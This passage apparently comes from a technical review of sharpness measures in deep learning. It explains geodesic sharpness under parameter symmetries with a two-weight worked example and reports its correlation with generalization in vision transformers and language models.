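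Da Silva and colleagues replace it with geodesic sharpness. They choose a metric that the full symmetry preserves, start from the trained network in a horizontal direction at a speed of at most $\rho$, and follow the geodesic for one unit of time. The sharpness is the largest rise in loss they can reach this way. Computing it requires gradients but no Hessian.

Sharpness measured along horizontal geodesics can differ from adaptive sharpness, as a product of two weights shows. Let $f(x)=uvx$ with $uv=1$, and use the relative metric $(\delta u/u)^2+(\delta v/v)^2$. Horizontal geodesics multiply $u$ and $v$ by the same exponentially growing factor, so within radius $\rho$ the product reaches at most $e^{\sqrt2\rho}$. Adaptive sharpness uses relative changes along a straight line, so the product reaches at most $(1+\rho/\sqrt2)^2$. These maximum products agree to first order in $\rho$, but at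 $\rho=0.5$ they are 2.03 for the geodesic and 1.83 for the straight line. On a single example with $x=y=1$, the squared error therefore rises by 1.06 along the geodesic and by 0.69 along the straight line.

When no exact geodesic is available, da Silva and colleagues use a second-order approximation. They report that terms beyond first order were crucial for recovering a correlation with generalization.

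They tested the measure with two symmetry-compatible metrics and used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure its correlation with generalization. For networks that multiply pairs of weights as in the example, they derived geodesic sharpness analytically and found a strong correlation on synthetic data. For large vision transformers and language models on image and text classification, they found stronger correlations than any they knew of from earlier work.

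This result counts against the claim that sharpness is largely uninformative for transformers, but a strong correlation supports the flat-minima argument only if sharper networks have the larger gap. Shoham and colleagues note that Andriushchenko and colleagues found cases of the opposite, where the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the gap were negatively correlated.

The correction works by changing how large a step the measure allows in directions of nonzero curvature. Deleting zero eigenvalues couldn't produce the improvement, because worst-case sharpness depends on the steepest directions, and directions of zero curvature contribute nothing to it at second order. Da Silva and colleagues say that symmetry alone doesn't determine the choice of metric, which they compare to preconditioning, the rescaling of parameters to speed up optimization.

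There are two possible reasons for the stronger correlation. Trained transformers may lie at very different points on their orbits, which would add noise to adaptive sharpness, or the new metric may weight changes to the function in a more useful way. Moving each trained network along its orbit and recording how much its adaptive sharpness varies would help to separate the two. If adaptive sharpness varied much less along the orbits than between networks, removing the symmetry could not explain much of the improvement.
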